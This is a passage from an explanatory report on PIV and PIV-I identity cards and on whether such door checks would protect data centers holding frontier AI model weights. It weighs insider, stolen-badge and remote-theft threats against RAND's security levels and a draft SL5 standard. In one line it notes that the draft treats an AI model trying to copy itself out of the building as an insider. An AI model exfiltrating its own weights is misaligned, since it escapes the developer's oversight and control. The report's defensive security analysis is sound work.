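Google also plans for insiders who have legitimate access to the server floor. It disables unneeded ports, encrypts stored data and locks some racks in enclosures with alarms. If someone opens an enclosure and then a machine inside it, the system can wipe sensitive data and disconnect the rack from the network. PIV guidance has no equivalent because it covers only who may enter.

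### PIV-I: a compatible card for companies

A company that wants the PIV card's cryptography can buy PIV-Interoperable (PIV-I) cards. According to GSA's *Personal Identity Verification Interoperable 101* (2022), applicants go through the same kind of identity proofing as for a PIV card, which includes appearing in person, showing two identity documents and giving biometrics. PIV-I cards are issued without a federal background investigation, so an agency can use one to confirm who the holder is but not whether anyone has vetted them.

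GSA's *Federal Workforce Identity Services* lists five issuers of PIV-I cards to businesses: Carillon Information Security, Entrust, the Foundation for Trusted Identity, IdenTrust and WidePoint. These issuers follow the Federal PKI Policy Authority's *X.509 Certificate Policy for the Federal Bridge Certification Authority* (2024). The "bridge" is a certification authority that connects outside issuers to the federal hierarchy, so that a federal door system can trace their certificates to a trusted authority. Independent auditors examine the issuers every year, and the issuers also submit sample cards for inspection.

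Carillon Federal Services charges $250 for a card that lasts three years, or about $83 a year. Equipping 500 people would cost $125,000 every three years, before travel, any new readers or volume discounts. Federal agencies can pay less. According to its *View price list*, GSA charges them $23 for enrollment, $30 for the card and $3.95 a month after the first 30 days, or about $191 over three years. GSA offers the service only to agencies, so a private company cannot get that price.

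WidePoint advertises PIV-I as an internal company badge that works for both computers and doors. It can run the whole process, train a customer's staff to enroll people and issue cards, or supply only the certificates if the customer already has an approved card management system. Some large contractors have their own certificate systems. The Defense Department added Booz Allen's PIV-I certificate authorities to its document on approved outside systems in 2016 and Boeing's SecureBadge in 2017. These entries show that the department can trust the companies' certificates, but they don't show whether the companies' own door readers check them.

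To secure a door with PIV-I cards, which cost $250 each, a company also needs readers and controllers that can perform PKI-CAK. If its readers collect only a number from the card, the company has recreated the CHUID method.

Non-federal PIV-I cards also all begin with the same 14 digits. Issuers must fill that part of the card number, the FASC-N, with nines because the format has no room for the many companies and local governments that might issue cards. If an old door system identifies cards only by those digits, one entry on its list matches all of them, and a visitor from any company could pass as the one the site meant to admit. GSA advises agencies not to use PIV-I cards at unattended entrances with such systems, and to identify the cards by their card UUID instead.

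Revocation involves the company as well as the issuer. Carillon Federal Services says its customer names an officer to report lost cards and request revocation. The Federal PKI Policy Authority requires issuers that operate online to publish revocation lists every 24 hours, so a data center can usually block a lost card faster through its own access list.

No agency has to accept a PIV-I card. *Personal Identity Verification (PIV) Interoperability For Non-Federal Issuers* (2009), the federal guidance that set out the idea, let each agency decide which outside cards to trust and for what purposes. GSA's current guide keeps that rule and adds that a PIV-I card can't replace a PIV card for anyone who is supposed to have one. The Department of Commerce, where the chemist works, limits its use further. Its *PIV-I* describes the card as an option for non-federal workers who need the department's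 computer systems for six months or less.

### A federal tenant in a shared building

If the laboratory rents a cage, a locked enclosure on a floor it shares with other Equinix customers, and designates it an Exclusion area, the cage door has to verify all three factors itself. Checks at the shared entrance do not count toward the three. Ferraiolo and colleagues advise federal tenants to make sure they have the bargaining power to install PIV checks. The laboratory would have the most bargaining power before it signs the lease.

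Equinix offers customers with a private cage two ways to use their own equipment. One is to add a card reader that works alongside Equinix's system. The laboratory's reader could not open the cage by itself, and the laboratory could not add its own biometric device. The laboratory would also have to give Equinix two cards for the reader. PIV issues each card to one identified person, so the laboratory would need another kind of badge for Equinix's staff.

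The other choice is to have Equinix remove its devices and install the laboratory's system. This would allow a three-factor door that combines PKI-CAK with a fingerprint comparison. Equinix must approve the order, and the laboratory becomes responsible for all access to the cage and for any harm caused by delays in getting in. Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency, so even this door would not control every entry.

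A laboratory that needs only one cabinet in a shared room has fewer options. The only electronic access control Equinix allows on such a cabinet is its own proximity card and PIN, so the laboratory cannot use PIV checks there. The chemist would prove two factors to Equinix's system, but an Exclusion area requires at least three, so the laboratory would have to keep its most sensitive data elsewhere.

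For private cages, Equinix can also require two authorized people to present their credentials within a set time before the door opens. PIV guidance has no such rule. Requiring two people would stop one employee from entering alone with valid credentials, which even a three-factor check cannot do.

The laboratory should also decide when Equinix staff may enter. Equinix's *Other operational changes* (2026) says its staff will not ask permission before entering a cage or cabinet for installations or routine maintenance, such as replacing lights, unless the customer has set a restriction through the portal.

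## Would PIV practice protect a facility that holds frontier model weights?

The weights of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, are the numbers it learned during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. PIV-style checks would keep out a stranger with a copied badge, and usually one with a stolen badge, but they would not stop an authorized engineer who takes a bribe or an intruder who breaks in over the network.

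### Where the weights are

Weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

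A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs only 4 bits per weight, because models still perform decently at that precision. A usable copy would then take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A company needs copies of the weights wherever it trains, studies or runs the model. It may train on one campus but run inference, which means using the finished model to answer requests, at many sites. Some customers also run models on their own premises. *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by FAR.AI, adds that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, although the speaker expected companies to move them into data centers.

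An office can matter to physical security even if it stores no copy of the weights, because an engineer's terminal there may be able to read or move them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group. These are the physical measures it suggests:

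| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Keep weights mainly with standard cloud providers, whose data centers have guards |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Admit only authorized people to data centers; restrict and log visitors; control secure office areas with the company's own ID readers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Put at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints between public space and the machines; sweep for intruders and unauthorized devices; hire testers to try to get in |
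| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Guard every route with people and electronic systems, so that no one or two people can get in without further approval; ban phones and laptops nearby |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Post several armed guards; let nobody work on the system alone; inspect devices about weekly; match the protection for sensitive compartmented information |

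Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND calls the levels benchmarks, not a standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND's measures do not specify how an ID reader should authenticate a card. A company could install the readers that SL2 requires and still use badges that are easy to copy. PIV methods would fill that gap.

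RAND would also limit how many people have access, which PIV guidance leaves to each agency. At SL3, it would allow no more than 50 people direct access to weights on an isolated network and no more than 20 people the ability to copy them. The number of people with access was one of the most disputed points. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless it fell to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic.

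### What has followed since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, published a first draft standard for the top level, SL5, in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Its goal is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider, although this draft has no measures specific to that threat.

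Much of the draft comes from the rules for SCIFs, the rooms used for classified intelligence work. Any equipment with network access to the protected weights must be in a "Red Zone" built to the applicable parts of those rules. The company's chief security officer or site security manager approves the room in place of a government official, and the company's own top clearance replaces a government clearance.

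Only people with that clearance may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Every entrance needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person. Thiergart and colleagues say these vestibules prevent both tailgating and credential sharing. The interlocking doors can stop tailgating, but an engineer who lends a colleague their card and PIN defeats any check that uses only those two factors. A biometric check is needed to prevent this, but the vestibule rule does not specifically require one.

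In 2024, RAND judged that no organization could yet achieve SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that companies could use proven technology to build SL5 sites for running finished models. Such a site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

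RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the methods and know-how behind a model, with five levels of their own. A company can centralize its weights on secured servers, but insights are harder to contain, and RAND warns that they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. An office floor that holds no weights may therefore still need strong physical access control.

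### What developers and the government have published

AI companies' safety frameworks match security measures to a model's capabilities. RAND's 2024 report cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023), and found that such policies had not yet defined concrete plans for security. That finding covers only early versions of the frameworks.

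METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a more specific promise. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote it for a hypothetical developer and drew mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, the developer commits to security that meets at least RAND's SL3 goals. A real company that made this promise would be aiming to stop crime syndicates and insiders, but an outsider could not tell from the promise alone which badge the company uses or whether its badge readers test a private key.

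Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft. The task force says that the people it acknowledges do not necessarily endorse the contents, so being named does not commit their companies to the draft.

The federal government has plans for high-security AI data centers but has not finished a standard for physical access to them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for these sites. NIST responded a year later with a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments on it until September 25, 2026. The draft covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and the staff to a related initiative, so it does not help a company choose an access badge.

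Related work may be under way. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a July 2026 workshop lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a security framework for AI data centers from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Security Industry Association (2026) also published general principles for data center security in July and plans to follow them with detailed practices.

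In a June 2026 memo, President Trump directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). On September 29, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president stressed working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Given that preference, the government seems unlikely to require particular badges at private AI sites soon.

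Outside the government, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that would include personnel and facility security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adapting a proven set of controls until an AI-specific standard exists. It warns that, outside classified settings, current data center standards rarely require enough protection against leaking electronic signals. A PIV reader does not prevent such leaks.

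### Six threats at one site

Suppose an AI company has a campus with an outer gate, an office floor and a hall that holds a frontier model's weights. Some terminals on the office floor can send commands to the machines in the hall.

The company uses PIV methods throughout. The gate uses PKI-CAK, the office floor uses PKI-AUTH with a PIN, and the hall uses PKI-CAK with a fingerprint comparison for three-factor authentication at that door. In this example, the site has ordinary doors and no guards, which isolates the effect of the card checks.

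| Threat | Do the checks stop, slow or miss it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen badge | Miss at the gate until someone blocks the card, slow at the office floor, stop at the hall | The thief may learn the PIN but does not have the owner's finger |
| Copied badge | Stop at all three | The copy lacks the private key |
| Dismissed employee | Miss until the company removes access, then stop | The card, PIN and finger are all genuine |
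| Bribed engineer with access | Miss | The engineer has permission to enter |
| Tampered controller | Slow | Good installation makes tampering harder, but a compromised controller can open the door for anyone |
| Remote intruder | Miss at the doors, possibly slow at the computers | The intruder never reaches a door |

The office floor is the weak point against a stolen badge. If the company also uses the cards for computer logins, as federal agencies do, a thief with an engineer's card and PIN can open the office door and log in to a terminal that controls the weights, without passing the fingerprint reader at the hall. The company could put those terminals behind a three-factor door as well, or require a separate hardware security key for work that involves the weights. RAND calls for hardware keys for such work at SL2 and above.

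PIV practice helps most against copied badges. RAND describes researchers who exploited a flaw in one hotel lock system to create master keys and others who forged hotel cards that used older radio technology. A private-key check would defeat a copied card at every door on the campus if the readers perform the check correctly and the card's signature method remains secure.

How soon a dismissed employee loses physical access depends on how quickly the company updates its own access list, because revoking the card's certificates alone could take nearly two days to take effect at the doors. Revocation is still worthwhile because it can also end computer logins that use the same card.

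An engineer who has been bribed, or whose family has been threatened, still passes every check. The engineer may not know who is paying. RAND notes that a foreign agency can pose as someone else and invent a purpose that suits the person's beliefs. The door log may help investigators later, but by then the thief may already have the weights.

Requiring two people to be present at all times makes this attack harder, because the thief has to recruit or deceive a second person. Colleagues can also help by noticing worrying behavior. RAND cites a Defense Department report that people had noticed such behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases in which employees were convicted of taking data.

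An attacker who tampers with a controller can bypass the card check. Mounting the controller on the secure side of the door and protecting its wiring make this harder. The company also needs a supplier that will repair flaws quickly. When researchers revealed a vulnerability in Onity hotel locks, the fix required new hardware in every affected lock, and RAND reports that Onity refused for months to pay for replacement circuit boards. An alarm system independent of the controller could detect a door that opens without a valid entry.

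A remote intruder might exploit a software flaw or use an employee's login. A PIV card can make logins harder to steal, but it does not fix software flaws. RAND's main answer to remote theft is to limit how much data can leave the machines. In one of its examples, a server that holds weights can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying the 500-gigabyte model would take about 143 years.

That limit makes physical access control more important, because an attacker who cannot get the weights out over the network has more reason to send someone into the hall for the drives. According to RAND, encryption alone would not make the drives safe, because someone with physical access can install equipment that captures the keys when an authorized person next uses the system.

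Some attackers would not use a badge. Robbers broke into a Chicago data center, incapacitated the guard and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years, according to RAND. In March 2026, drones hit Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East and caused temporary outages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). The drones threatened the service more than the secrecy of any weights, but a company that wants to protect both has to plan for such attacks separately.

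### The case for adopting PIV practice

The best argument for PIV practice is its strong card check. PKI-CAK leaves no secret in the door system for a thief to steal, which is especially useful to a company that keeps weights at several sites, some of them run by other companies.

Attackers may choose an easier route than the door. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and only seven involve unauthorized physical access. A card check mainly addresses two of those seven, direct entry and evasion of the access control system. RAND also points out that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, which is a good reason to secure the doors even if the network is strong, without spending the whole security budget on them.

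Federal agencies also benefit from sharing a minimum standard for vetting people. AI companies, cloud providers and maintenance contractors could save effort and avoid misunderstandings if they agreed on one too.

The federal minimum for vetting is low for people who guard something a foreign intelligence service wants, and deeper vetting can fail too. RAND mentions Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Thiergart and colleagues consider private vetting "inherently limited" and think companies may need government help. Their top tier requires interviews with the employee and references, continuous monitoring, and new screening every 13 months, while RAND asked for screening every six months at SL3.

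Vetting employees also creates sensitive records that could be stolen. Thiergart and colleagues want every employee to fill out a private version of the SF-86, the government's long background questionnaire. RAND notes that hackers based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to take tens of millions of SF-86 records from the Office of Personnel Management. A company that collects such forms would have to protect them almost as carefully as the weights, because someone recruiting insiders could use them to choose whom to bribe or threaten.

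Access to tested products is a more modest benefit. A private company can buy from GSA's Approved Products List without joining a federal program. Products on the list are less likely to have ordinary faults, such as a reader that accepts revoked cards, but GSA's tests do not guarantee that a state hasn't tampered with the equipment before delivery.

### The case against relying on it

Most employees of an AI company are not eligible for a federal PIV card, because they do not need long-term access to federal buildings or computer systems. The company can still use the technology by buying PIV-I cards or by applying the same methods to its own cards.

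Foreign staff are harder to vet. An AI company may employ researchers from many countries, and a US background check may reveal little about someone who has recently arrived. PIV rules do not exclude foreign nationals, but the company would still have to decide whom to trust with the weights, and a better card would not help with that decision. It could issue the same card to everyone and base access to the hall on a separate review. If it adopted SCIF-style rules in full, it might have to exclude or escort some of its own researchers, which would slow its work.

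The Transportation Security Administration's 2018 estimate averaged about $117,000 per facility. At that rate, covering 100 inference sites would cost $11.7 million. This is only a rough guide because data centers have different doors and existing equipment, but a large AI company could probably afford that amount.

Limited control over the building may be a bigger obstacle than cost. A developer that rents space may be unable to change the operator's card readers, and the operator's technicians need access too. RAND considers a shared room insufficient for SL4 and above. A developer could keep its most capable models at a few sites it controls and run less sensitive ones elsewhere. It could also limit what a technician at the rack can see by using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts strongly favored this approach,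 but RAND warned in 2024 that versions for AI chips did not yet protect against physical attacks.

The objections about insiders and network theft are the most serious, because PIV-style doors do little to stop either. Supporters can fairly answer that federal agencies never intended the card to stop them alone. Still, a visible improvement such as new card readers could lead managers to think the weights are safe. If a company can afford only one project this year, limiting how much data can leave the weight servers would probably protect the weights better than replacing badges that staff already use together with a fingerprint check.

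### PIV cards, PIV-I cards or only the methods

Federal PIV cards require a federal sponsor, so a company can't order them for its own building. An agency would have to decide that particular employees need long-term access to the agency's facilities or systems, usually because of a contract. The company could register those employees' cards at its own doors, but it would still need another badge for everyone else.

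The company might also want its doors to accept federal visitors' PIV cards. Suppose the Commerce Department sends the chemist to test whether a new model gives dangerous advice about chemicals. The company could register her card at the gate and give her access to one meeting room for one day. She would not need a company badge, and her card would not entitle her to enter the weight hall.

Private companies can get PIV-I cards. A company would choose an approved issuer, send its staff through in-person identity proofing, and appoint someone to report lost cards and departures. One issuer charges $250 per card, so cards for 1,000 people would cost $250,000 every three years, about a third of one percent of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The company would also have to do its own background checks and install readers that test each card's private key.

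PIV-I best suits a company that shares sites with contractors or works with federal agencies, because the contractors and agencies can check the cards without trusting the company's own issuing system. The company also doesn't have to design a card system itself. RAND advises organizations near SL1 or SL2 to rely on existing authentication products, because their own designs are more likely to introduce flaws.

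**Copying only the methods** gives the company the most freedom. It could issue smart cards with private keys under its own certification authority, enroll foreign staff under its own rules, and revoke a card within minutes. But it would have to do the work that accredited issuers do for PIV: protect the key that signs every certificate, require two people to approve each card, check identity documents and biometrics, and keep revocation data current at every site.

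Outsiders would have little reason to trust such a card without evidence. The physical break-in tests that RAND recommends at SL3 could supply some of that evidence if, at each door, the testers try a copied badge, a revoked badge and a badge with a certificate from a fake issuer. The company would also have to share the results with its partners.
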